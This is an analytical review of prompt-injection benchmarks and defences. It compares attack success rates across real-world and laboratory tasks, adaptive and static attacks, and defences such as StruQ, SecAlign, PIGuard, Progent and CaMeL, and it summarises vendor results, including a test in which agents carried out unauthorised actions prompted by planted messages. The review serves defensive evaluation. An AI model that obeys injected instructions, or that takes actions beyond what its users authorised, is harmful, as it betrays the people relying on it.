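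By this standard, an attack can succeed even if the application still performs its own task and nobody is harmed. For example, an attack succeeds if a companion chatbot answers an injected question about electric cars, although the chatbot would probably have answered the same question from its user. A spam filter that gave the same answer would clearly be malfunctioning.

### Real prompts were easier to attack

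The table gives the ASR in each setting for the three main models: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4o-mini.

| Target task | Injected task | Instruction | Queries | Llama 3 | Mixtral | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world | Compliant | Simple | 12,900 | 71.50% | 73.57% | 41.94% |
| Real-world | Compliant | Complex | 41,280 | 46.43% | 53.34% | 28.44% |
| Real-world | Non-compliant | Simple | 14,850 | 20.13% | 19.00% | 12.96% |
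| Real-world | Non-compliant | Complex | 47,520 | 12.55% | 13.06% | 8.02% |
| Laboratory | Compliant | Simple | 3,010 | 33.65% | 58.84% | 18.04% |
| Laboratory | Compliant | Complex | 9,632 | 14.80% | 31.47% | 7.84% |
| Laboratory | Non-compliant | Simple | 3,465 | 10.53% | 14.00% | 4.27% |
| Laboratory | Non-compliant | Complex | 11,088 | 3.79% | 7.49% | 2.78% |

On Llama 3, attacks succeeded 32.04 per cent of the time against real-world tasks and 11.86 per cent against laboratory tasks. The attack success rate was 39.71 per cent for simple instructions and 24.63 per cent for complex ones.

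The paper's text gives success rates of 48.44 per cent for compliant injected tasks and 13.29 per cent for non-compliant ones. Weighting the table's rates by their numbers of queries gives 46.1 and 12.7 per cent. Both printed figures are about 1.05 times the weighted ones, which would happen if someone added up the results for 21 instructions and divided by 20. Either way, compliant tasks succeed far more often, so the statement in the paper's conclusion that non-compliant tasks are more likely to succeed is wrong.

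Changing one component at a time gives 36 comparisons across the three models, and the real-world, compliant or simple version has the higher ASR in every one. But all three models were tested on the same 37 target tasks, so this consistency doesn't show that a different sample of applications would produce the same gap.

The choice of target tasks also affects how the models compare. With compliant tasks and simple instructions, Llama 3 and Mixtral were almost equally vulnerable on real-world prompts. On laboratory tasks, Llama 3 looked much safer, at 33.65 per cent against Mixtral's 58.84 per cent.

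### Open-ended tasks and ordinary requests

Cui and colleagues attribute the gap in ASR between target tasks to how broad the tasks are. Many of the real prompts set no particular topic and place few restrictions on the user, so the model can mistake the injected task for a second request. On Llama 3, the most vulnerable application was the companion chatbot, with an ASR of 63.24 per cent, compared with 5.95 per cent for spam detection, which allows only two answers. Players in Gandalf also made the least progress against narrower applications.

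If breadth is the cause, being real does not in itself make an application more vulnerable. One of the custom GPTs, which converts technical descriptions of web services from one fixed format to another, also had a low ASR.

The position of the attack may also contribute. In the paper's examples, the attack on a real-world application comes straight after the user's request, and nothing marks it as outside content. In the spam example, it comes at the end of a text message that the model is classifying. People often ask a chatbot for two things at once, so a model may be more likely to carry out an extra request when it directly follows the user's own.

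Laboratory tasks are not always hard to attack. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used the same seven tasks as both target and injected tasks. On GPT-4o-mini, an attack that Cui and colleagues class as simple had a success score of 0.68 out of 1. In Cui and colleagues' comparable setting, the ASR for the same model is 18.04 per cent. The two studies score success differently, but the gap suggests that the low laboratory rates depend heavily on the injected tasks.

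Safety training explains the results for injected tasks, because it teaches models to refuse harmful requests. On Llama 3, 32 of the 99 non-compliant tasks failed with every application and instruction. Most of these involved obvious harms such as malware, fraud and cruelty to animals. Milder deceptions often succeeded, and the three most successful non-compliant tasks were all clickbait, with ASRs above 61 per cent.

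Cui and colleagues suggest that complex instructions do worse because they resemble attacks that models have learned to refuse, while simple ones look like normal user input. But the two labels are imprecise. One "complex" instruction is a short, direct order, and it ranked third of the 21 on GPT-4o-mini. GCG ranked near the middle on Llama 3 and Mixtral, partly because the attacker in this study can't see the system prompt and so can't tailor the text to it.

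### What the attention scores explain

The researchers also looked for a cause inside Llama 3. A language model chooses each token by giving different weights to the earlier ones. This process, called attention, runs in many parallel units called heads. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that some heads shift attention away from the original instruction during an injection, and that more successful attacks left less attention on it.

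Their focus score measures this shift. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, give the version in the public software. For one head,

$$\text{FS} = \frac{A(I)}{A(I)+A(D)}$$

where $A(I)$ is the attention from the last token of the input to the instruction and $A(D)$ is the attention to the data. The final score averages the heads that best separate normal inputs from attacks. The table sets Cui and colleagues' focus scores beside the ASRs for Llama 3.

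| Injected task and instruction | Focus, laboratory | Focus, real-world | ASR, laboratory | ASR, real-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.631 | 0.693 | n/a | n/a |
| Compliant, simple | 0.474 | 0.466 | 33.65% | 71.50% |
| Compliant, complex | 0.360 | 0.361 | 14.80% | 46.43% |
| Non-compliant, simple | 0.502 | 0.507 | 10.53% | 20.13% |
| Non-compliant, complex | 0.377 | 0.383 | 3.79% | 12.55% |

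If lost focus caused attacks to succeed, lower scores should come with higher ASRs. Compliant tasks do score lower than non-compliant ones, but only by 0.02 to 0.04, while their ASRs are about three to four times as high.

For target tasks, the scores under attack are nearly the same in the laboratory and real-world columns, although the ASRs differ by a factor of two or more. Cui and colleagues point instead to the size of the drop in score, since real-world tasks start from a higher score. Elsewhere in the table, however, a larger drop does not always mean a higher ASR. Non-compliant tasks with complex instructions cut the laboratory score by 0.254 and had the lowest ASR, 3.79 per cent, while compliant tasks with simple instructions cut the real-world score by less, 0.227, and had the highest ASR.

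Complex instructions are the most direct counterexample to the account, because they draw away the most attention but succeed less often. Many of them are long, and their length alone may attract attention. The model could still refuse to follow them because of its safety training.

Other tests show that the same score can mean different things for different inputs. Kawasaki and Lee used it to separate attacks from clean inputs and measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a random attack looks more suspicious than a random clean input (0.5 is chance). With the original choice of heads, the AUROC for Llama 3 was 0.92 on short prompts but 0.53 on the long tool outputs in AgentDojo, though the AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases. In one of Jia and colleagues' benchmarks, every attack looked more suspicious than every clean input by focus score, yet the detector missed 69 per cent of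 attacks at its fixed threshold. Average scores are therefore a poor way to compare how vulnerable different kinds of task are.

### Six defences and two ways to average them

For the defence tests, Cui and colleagues kept all the target tasks and instructions but used one injected task from each of 37 types. They tested each defence against 28,749 attacks on Llama 3. The defensive prompt is an instruction to ignore unrelated requests. Datamarking and encoding are forms of Spotlighting. Datamarking puts a special character between the words of outside text, and encoding converts that text into a code. StruQ and SecAlign retrain the model. The last column is a recalculation that gives the two groups of target tasks equal weight.

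| Defence | Laboratory | Real-world | Total | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.93% | 33.36% | 29.87% | 24.1% |
| Defensive prompt | 8.18% | 28.10% | 24.33% | 18.1% |
| Paraphrasing | 10.24% | 26.10% | 23.10% | 18.2% |
| Datamarking | 4.23% | 23.56% | 19.90% | 13.9% |
| SecAlign | 0.39% | 10.18% | 8.33% | 5.3% |
| StruQ | 1.16% | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.7% |
| Encoding | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.1% |

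The total without a defence is close to the real-world rate because 30 of the 37 target tasks are real-world:

$$\frac{30\times33.36 + 7\times14.93}{37} = 29.87$$

Weighting the laboratory and real-world tasks equally gives $(33.36+14.93)/2$, or about 24.1 per cent. With 30 laboratory tasks and seven real-world ones, the same two rates would have produced a total of 18.4 per cent. Complex instructions outnumber simple ones by 16 to 5, which lowers the total, and weighting those two groups equally would raise it to 33.7 per cent. No developer's applications or attackers come in exactly these proportions, so none of these totals is the true one.

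Weighting can also change which defence looks better. Paraphrasing beats the defensive prompt by more than a point in the total, but with equal weight they are level. (The paper's text swaps the totals for paraphrasing and datamarking. The table's own columns confirm the figures above.)

The choice of model makes a bigger difference. On GPT-4o-mini, the defensive prompt cut the total from 19.25 to 6.25 per cent and datamarking cut it to 10.11 per cent, whereas datamarking was the more effective of the two on Llama 3. With paraphrasing, the total was 19.68 per cent. Cui and colleagues conclude that defences in the prompt work better on stronger models, which holds for the defensive prompt and datamarking but not for paraphrasing.

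The CISPA researchers also tested InjecGuard, a separate classifier, and list its ASR as 19.31 per cent. This is the share of attacks it failed to flag, whether or not the model would have obeyed them, so it shouldn't be ranked with the other ASRs. It is also an average, and InjecGuard missed more than 70 per cent of the attacks for four of the instructions and at most 30 per cent for any other.

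### StruQ and SecAlign change places

StruQ trains a model to follow instructions only from a part of the input reserved for them. SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, trains a model on pairs of replies to prefer the one that ignores the injection. A developer who tested only laboratory tasks would choose SecAlign, which let through 0.39 per cent of attacks, compared with 1.16 per cent for StruQ. On real-world prompts, however, StruQ did better, letting through 0.30 per cent compared with SecAlign's 10.18 per cent.

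SecAlign's weakness on real-world tasks is much better established than its lead on laboratory tasks. The laboratory rates correspond to about 21 successes for SecAlign and 63 for StruQ out of 5,439 attacks, few enough for errors by the judge to matter. The real-world rates correspond to about 2,370 successes for SecAlign and 70 for StruQ out of 23,310 attacks.

Jia and colleagues tested published versions of both models on the laboratory tasks and found that neither was consistently more resistant there either. Against a simple attack, StruQ did slightly better, with an attack score of 0.03 to SecAlign's 0.06. Against GCG with full access to the model, StruQ's score rose to 0.80 and SecAlign's to 0.24. StruQ's low rates in the CISPA study were measured against attackers who knew far less about the target.

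Gong, Wang and Liu (2026), in *LocalAlign*, found a similar gap between tasks for Meta-SecAlign. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the defence cut the ASR to 0.3 per cent on the laboratory tasks but only to 44 and 45 per cent on two sets of questions about documents. They attribute this to training examples in which the attacker's goal is unrelated to the user's. A model can learn to reject an irrelevant sum in a weather report and still recommend the wrong product when a planted instruction names it. Geng and colleagues also report that defences struggle when the injected task resembles the target task. An open-ended chatbot may pose the same problem, since few requests are clearly outside its job, but that would not explain why StruQ did so well.

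### Low success rates and useless applications

Encoding has the lowest ASR in the table because Llama 3 often can't decode the text, much as Phi-3 may have failed to process marked emails in LLMail-Inject. Cui and colleagues report that many replies were meaningless. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), who proposed the method in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, had already recommended it only for the most capable models, because GPT-4 handled encoded text well in their tests while GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse at its ordinary tasks.

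Cui and colleagues credit StruQ and SecAlign with preserving utility but give no utility scores for any defence. Jia and colleagues measured utility on the seven laboratory tasks, where the undefended Llama 3 scored 0.65, the StruQ version 0.54 and the SecAlign version 0.48. The CISPA team also found that when an attack on the grammar corrector contained a long run of repeated characters, SecAlign's reply degenerated into repetition in 31 of 37 cases. Such a reply can count as a successful defence, but it would fail a benchmark that checks task completion.

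### GPT-5 mini: more refusals, but more successful attacks

An appendix repeats the undefended test on GPT-5 mini. The overall ASR was 24.20 per cent, lower than for Llama 3 (28.00) and Mixtral (32.22) but higher than for the older GPT-4o-mini (16.64). The three contrasts held:

| Component | Higher ASR | Lower ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Target task | Real-world, 28.3% | Laboratory, 6.62% |
| Injected task | Compliant, 43.14% | Non-compliant, 10.26% |
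| Instruction | Simple, 32.05% | Complex, 21.74% |

The middle row is probably a little too high, as it was for Llama 3, because its two rates imply an overall ASR of 25.5 per cent.

GPT-5 mini never performed 40 of the 99 non-compliant tasks, compared with 29 for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-5 mini performed compliant tasks much more often than GPT-4o-mini, whose ASR on them works out at about 28 per cent. Training a model to refuse harmful content does not teach it to ignore harmless requests that come from an attacker.

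### Copied prompts without the rest of the application

For ethical reasons, the researchers attacked copies of publicly disclosed system prompts rather than the live applications. The test leaves out any uploaded files a custom GPT has, any connections to other services, and any filtering of inputs and outputs by OpenAI. It also runs the prompts on models that the prompts' developers hadn't chosen, including Llama 3 and Mixtral, which OpenAI's platform doesn't offer. The three main models date from 2024, and the defence tests didn't include the newer GPT-5 mini.

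The study also excludes tools. Cui and colleagues argue that tools affect the outcome of an attack but not whether the model accepts the injected instruction. That is reasonable for a study of how models respond to text, but LLMail-Inject counted an attack only if the model called the email tool with the right details. In the CISPA test, a branding adviser fails if it answers an unrelated injected question, and the ASR does not measure whether an assistant built on the same model would send someone's private email to a stranger.

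## AutoDojo: ten defences under fixed and adapting attacks

Unlike the CISPA study, which left out tools, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use them to pay bills, post messages and manage shopping orders. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The benchmark tests each defence against a static attack and an adaptive one, which is revised after feedback on how often earlier versions succeeded. Its tasks and simulated applications come from two earlier benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

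### AgentDojo: programs that check what the agent did

Meta-SecAlign looked almost immune to attack on the AgentDojo benchmark. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four environments: an office suite with email, a calendar and files; a Slack chat workspace; a travel agency; and an online bank. Each is a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent's actions change the stored data but harm nobody.

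The environments have 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or inviting a colleague to Slack. They also have 27 injection tasks, which are attackers' goals, such as obtaining a security code. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment:

$$40\times6 + 21\times5 + 20\times7 + 16\times9 = 629 \text{ cases}$$

A short program for each task checks the agent's answer and the state of the environment to determine whether the agent completed the task. Debenedetti and colleagues chose programs over a language model as judge because an attack that takes over the agent might take over the judge too. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of AgentDojo's checks are too strict and fail an agent that did the user's task but also sent an extra message. Correcting these checks and the placement of some attacks raised the measured utility of undefended GPT-4o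 under attack by more than 18 per cent.

Besides the attack success rate (ASR), AutoDojo uses AgentDojo's two measures of utility:

- Clean utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present. AgentDojo calls this benign utility.
- Utility under attack is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task although the data it reads contain an attack.

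An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's, or neither, so utility under attack can't be calculated from the ASR. For example, undefended GPT-4o-mini had a utility under attack of 42.4 per cent and an ASR of 58.6 per cent against AutoDojo's static attack. These add up to 101 per cent, so the agent completed both tasks in at least a few cases.

Debenedetti and colleagues warned against relying on a fixed set of attacks, because a defence against any particular attack is easy to build. They intended other researchers to add new attacks. But according to Ma and colleagues, most defences have been tested only against the attacks supplied with benchmarks like AgentDojo.

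Testing only with existing attacks can make an agent look much safer than it is. In January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's office environment. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the strongest succeeded 81 per cent of the time on user tasks set aside for testing. Like the LLMail-Inject contestants, they adapted their attacks by hand. AutoDojo automates this process, which is slow to repeat manually for every defence and model.

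### AgentDyn: tasks the agent can't plan in advance

For most AgentDojo tasks, an agent can work out all the necessary actions from the user's request alone. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. A defence can therefore get good results by blocking any action outside the original plan. It can also do so by removing every instruction that comes from an outside source, because few of those in AgentDojo are helpful.

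AgentDyn has 60 user tasks in shopping, GitHub (a site for sharing program code) and daily life. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from outside the conversation. For example, a shop may refuse to complete an order until the agent enters a code sent to the user's inbox. With 28 attacker goals, the tasks make 560 cases.

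Several defences that did well on AgentDojo were almost unusable here. With GPT-4o, the ProtectAI classifier reduced clean utility from 53.3 per cent to 0, and the PIGuard classifier reduced it to 10 per cent. CaMeL, which writes a fixed program from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text, stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the models.

### Ten defences in three families

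Ma and colleagues tested two defences that change the prompt, four that filter what the agent reads, and four that restrict what the agent can do.

- Prompt-level defences: Reminder puts a warning before the output of each tool, and Spotlighting marks where that output begins and ends.
- Filters: PromptGuard, PIGuard and ProtectAI are classifiers that check tool output sentence by sentence, and the application deletes any sentence they flag. DataFilter is a fine-tuned language model that returns the text without any instructions it considers injected.
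- System-level defences: Progent sets rules for which tools the agent may use and updates them during the task. DRIFT plans the agent's steps and has a model check whether later actions fit the plan. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from. ROPE, for example, can block a payment if the account number came from an untrusted document and not from the user.

The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. All five ran AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites (environments with their tasks), which together have 57 user tasks and 389 attack cases. The team left out the office suite because, in preliminary tests, the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in more than half of its cases. To save money, the team ran AgentDyn's three suites on only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

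### Results on GPT-4o-mini

The table pools the three AgentDojo suites.

| Defence | Clean utility | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
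| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard and CaMeL stopped every static attack. CaMeL also stopped every adaptive attack, but 28.0 per cent of them succeeded against PIGuard. Under adaptive attacks, the ASR also rose from 12.6 to 33.4 per cent for DataFilter, from 7.2 to 15.4 per cent for ProtectAI and from 2.6 to 6.4 per cent for DRIFT. A developer choosing by static ASR would have preferred PIGuard to Progent, although adaptive attacks succeeded more than three times as often against PIGuard as against Progent.

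PIGuard reduced clean utility by 22.8 percentage points, ProtectAI by 19.3, DRIFT by 17.6 and DataFilter by 1.8. With 57 user tasks, DataFilter's loss amounts to one task and PIGuard's to 13. Ma and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. DataFilter's loss could therefore be due to chance, but PIGuard's is much harder to explain that way.

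### Restricting actions and tracking information

All four system-level defences kept the adaptive ASR below 8 per cent on GPT-4o-mini, and it never exceeded 9 per cent in the published results for the other models. The defences differed greatly in how much they reduced utility. CaMeL was the most effective, but GPT-4o-mini completed only 15 of the 57 tasks with it, compared with 38 without a defence. CaMeL also reduced clean utility the most on four of the five models.

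Progent and ROPE look like better compromises. The paper reports losses of no more than 7 points for them, which holds for the three models in its main discussion. Its full results show larger losses on the other two models, where Progent lost 10.6 points on DeepSeek-v4-Flash and ROPE lost 10.5 on GPT-5.4-mini.

On AgentDyn's less predictable tasks, Progent was no longer a good compromise. The next table compares the two benchmarks on GPT-4o-mini.

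| Defence | Clean utility, AgentDojo | Clean utility, AgentDyn | Adaptive ASR, AgentDojo | Adaptive ASR, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 46.7% | 52.4% | 59.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 18.3% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 43.3% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

With Progent, GPT-4o-mini completed only four of AgentDyn's 60 tasks. Li and colleagues saw a similar loss on other models. They found that Progent has difficulty assigning the right permissions when there are many tools, and that its mistakes build up over a long task until it blocks almost every useful tool.

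ROPE kept most of its utility on GPT-4o-mini but lost 11.7 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also developed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be valuable. However, two of those four also worked on PIGuard and DRIFT, which did not perform well in the benchmark.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) also found no defence that reliably combined strong security with high utility. In *MetaPI*, they converted three benchmarks of ordinary agent work into tests of indirect injection and ran adaptive attacks on defences that included CaMeL, DRIFT and Meta-SecAlign.

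### One defence in three applications

PIGuard's overall ASR of 28.0 per cent combines very different results. These are the figures for GPT-4o-mini in each suite.

| Suite | Clean utility, no defence | Clean utility, PIGuard | Adaptive ASR, no defence | Adaptive ASR, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 56.3% | 56.3% | 67.4% | 56.3% |
| Slack | 76.2% | 52.4% | 55.2% | 15.2% |
| Travel | 65.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 8.6% |

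In banking, PIGuard did not reduce the number of completed tasks, but it stopped few of the adaptive attacks. In travel, it stopped most adaptive attacks, but the agent completed 5 of the 20 tasks instead of 13. The static ASR was zero in all three suites, so a static test would have shown only the differences in utility and made banking look like the ideal place to use PIGuard.

### When a low rate belongs to the model

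With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no defence, the static attack succeeded in one of 389 cases (0.3 per cent). Almost any defence added to this model would therefore have a near-zero static ASR. With PIGuard, the static ASR was 0.0 per cent, a reduction of one case, but clean utility fell from 70.2 to 47.4 per cent. With ProtectAI, the static ASR was 2.8 per cent, higher than with no defence. Reporting only the defended ASR would make the model's own resistance look like protection from the two filters.

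A static ASR may also be low because the model saw the attack in training. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained many newer models on widely used attacks, including the standard AgentDojo attack that AutoDojo uses as its static attack. They therefore based their main comparison of defences on somewhat older models, where more attacks succeed without a defence.

AutoDojo's adaptive attack raised the ASR on undefended Haiku 4.5 only to 1.8 per cent, but a more persistent attack succeeded far more often in another test. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) attacked browser agents on 1,024 tasks, making up to 64 attempts at each and stopping at the first success. Against Haiku 4.5, the original attacks succeeded on 0.59 per cent of tasks and the adapted ones on 78.81 per cent. Some of these attacks only changed the agent's answer. When the attacker aimed to change the application itself, which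 is closer to AutoDojo's goals, the adaptive ASR was 59.45 per cent.

The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so the difference in the number of attempts may not explain the whole gap. But neither the 0.3 nor the 1.8 per cent shows that Haiku 4.5 can safely run without a defence.

### How much the user leaves open

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much of the decision the user leaves to outside content.

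- In a fully specified task, the request gives the action and all its details, such as changing the user's address to one written in the request. Questions that only require looking something up also belong here if the request determines the answer.
- A task with a parameter left open gives the action but not every detail. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the amount and recipient are in the file.
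- A task with the action left open doesn't specify what to do. One user asks the agent to carry out everything on a to-do list on a web page.

If the user tells an agent to follow a to-do list, the agent is supposed to obey text from outside the conversation, so it has less reason to reject an extra item from an attacker. Ma and colleagues argue that real users often leave details open, as 40 of the 57 tasks in the AgentDojo suites do.

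The table gives the ASR for each type of task on GPT-4o-mini.

| Type of task | Cases | Static, no defence | Adaptive, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 127 | 43.3% | 17.3% |
| Parameter left open | 238 | 63.9% | 31.1% |
| Action left open | 24 | 87.5% | 54.2% |

With PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded about three times as often when the action was left open as when the task was fully specified. Attacks also succeeded more often on open actions when there was no defence, so neither PIGuard nor the adaptive attack created this pattern.

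The rates for open actions are imprecise, since the 24 cases come from only four user tasks. The difference may also partly reflect the applications. All four tasks are in banking or Slack, while 91 of the 127 fully specified cases are in travel, which was harder to attack even without a defence. Banking is the only one of these suites with all three types, and only one of its tasks leaves the action open.

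AgentDyn has 12 tasks with open actions and provides better evidence. In its GitHub suite, the ASR for fully specified tasks never exceeded 25.4 per cent with any defence or attack, but for tasks with open actions it reached 77.8 per cent. The shopping suite had a similar gap, though again with only one open-action task. The daily life suite did not show this pattern. With no defence on GPT-4o-mini, the ASR was above 66 per cent for all three types of task. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent followed much the same steps whatever the request, and so read much the same hostile text.

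System-level defences seemed to remove the difference. On the three main models, no type of task had an ASR above 11 per cent with Progent, DRIFT or ROPE. When a request leaves the action open, Progent and DRIFT often permit only tools that read information, so the agent can't make the change the attacker wants, but it may not be able to make the changes the user wants either. This protection was weaker on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, where 5 of the 24 adaptive attacks on such requests succeeded against Progent.

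Ma and colleagues labelled the tasks by hand and acknowledge that others might disagree with some of the labels. For example, one of the four AgentDojo tasks with an open action simply asks the agent to read a web page. That task could also be labelled as fully specified, and relabelling it would remove 5 of the 24 cases.

In open tasks it can also be unclear what counts as an attack. *MetaPI* proposes that text from someone with a legitimate role in a task is an injection only if that person is using it to decide something they have no right to decide. A company that sends a bill may set the amount, so a higher amount is ordinary data, but the company has no right to ask for the user's password. AgentDojo doesn't always follow this distinction. Li and colleagues object that it places one attack in the main text of a harmless colleague's website, where a defence can't tell whether the colleague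 wrote it. AutoDojo uses AgentDojo's environments unchanged.

### A small attack budget

AutoDojo allowed only six rounds of revision for each attack. Doubling this limit raised the overall ASR against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini from 28.0 to 30.8 per cent, with most of the gain on travel tasks. More powerful attackers might do much better. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers with ample resources and full knowledge of the defences beat most prompt-based and filter-based defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

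A low adaptive ASR may therefore mean only that the search for an attack was too short. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a different defence, tried an automated adaptive attack that made no progress against most of the defended models. It doesn't report this as robustness, because a failed search is not evidence that no successful attack exists.

Progent and DRIFT both use a second model, and Ma and colleagues used a cheaper one while revising the adaptive attacks than in the final tests. This further handicapped the attacks, which were adapted to slightly different defences, and the team regards the resulting ASRs as lower bounds.

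In 5 of the 11 configurations on GPT-4o-mini, including the one without a defence, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. The gap was larger on undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the adaptive attack succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time and the static one 50.4 per cent. This happened because AutoDojo measures what adaptation adds by reporting only newly written attacks, even if an older one worked better. A real attacker could use the older attack, so the higher of the two rates is the better estimate of a developer's risk, and even that may be too low.

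## How developers and security firms test current models by application

AutoDojo's main tests used small or inexpensive models. For the most capable models of 2026, much of the evidence on prompt injection comes from the companies that build them. When these companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model's abilities, risks and safety test results. Security firms also run their own tests, and one firm, PromptArmor, has published ASRs for 22 models.

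### Anthropic: separate results for each application

Anthropic divides its tests against adaptive attackers into coding, computer use and browser use. In computer use, the model operates a graphical interface by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Anthropic also reports on attacks by outside specialists and on a live bug bounty, which rewards people for finding attacks that work.

Attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, varied widely by application. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts, even without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. In computer use with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

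These last two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so the computer-use test may have had only 14 scenarios. If so, the safeguards stopped the attacker in only three more scenarios, too few to estimate reliably how much they help. The difference between coding and computer use is much too large to depend on three scenarios.

By July, browser attacks had become much harder. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The model is well protected against this test, but "solved" is too strong a word. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all similar ones, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The result also covers only the attacks that Anthropic tried.

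### OpenAI: near-perfect scores against its own attacker

OpenAI runs separate internal tests for direct and indirect injection, both using attacks from GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 99.79 per cent of indirect ones, an indirect ASR of 0.21 per cent. The indirect ASR for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 3.77 per cent, 18 times as high. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the same figure for Sol, along with 3.32 per cent for Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna, two other models in the GPT-5.6 family.

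These rates are averages over many queries in different environments. OpenAI also used to report two narrower tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", but has retired them because recent models score so highly. Retiring them makes sense for measuring progress, but it leaves fewer results for particular applications.

GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist injection, and a model trained against one attacker may resist that attacker better than others. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker not used in training, but the card describes no such precaution for the GPT-Red injection tests.

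### The same models against attacks from a public contest

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public contests called the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Arena. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from the contests held in the first quarter of 2026 and in April. The attacks cover coding, computer use and other tools, and the attackers' goals include stealing or destroying data, taking over a system and making unauthorised payments.

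Here the ASR is the estimated probability that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds. It was 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that Astra had its safeguards on but doesn't say whether Sol did. If Sol ran without them, part of the improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the model.

The ASR fell about threefold in the Gray Swan test, compared with 18-fold in OpenAI's internal test. Counting 15 attempts instead of one explains only a little of this difference. If each attempt had succeeded independently at the internal rates, the chance of a success within 15 attempts would have been about 44 per cent for Sol and 3 per cent for Astra, still a 14-fold drop. Training against GPT-Red may partly explain the difference, since the contest's attacks came from other sources.

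The Gray Swan set is also static. OpenAI released Astra in September, so contestants in the spring could not have adapted these attacks to the finished model. Attackers who could study Astra's replies might do better than 8.5 per cent.

Anthropic also uses a Gray Swan benchmark. According to The Decoder, the ASR after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, 2.6 for Mythos 5, 2.8 for Fable 5 and 5.5 for the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5's rate is much lower than GPT-6 Astra's, but the comparison is fair only if both companies used the same attacks and equivalent safeguards, which the benchmark's name and the number of attempts do not establish. Some attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in this test, so its perfect browser result does not extend to every application.

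### OpenAI's message-board test

One of the most informative tests in the GPT-6 Astra card is listed under alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) rather than prompt injection. An agent has a browsing task but no internet connection. It can reach a simulated message board, where planted messages urge it to reveal private information, approve illicit access or otherwise act improperly. This is indirect injection in the terms used for the other benchmarks.

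| Model | Tried to communicate | Carried out an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% |

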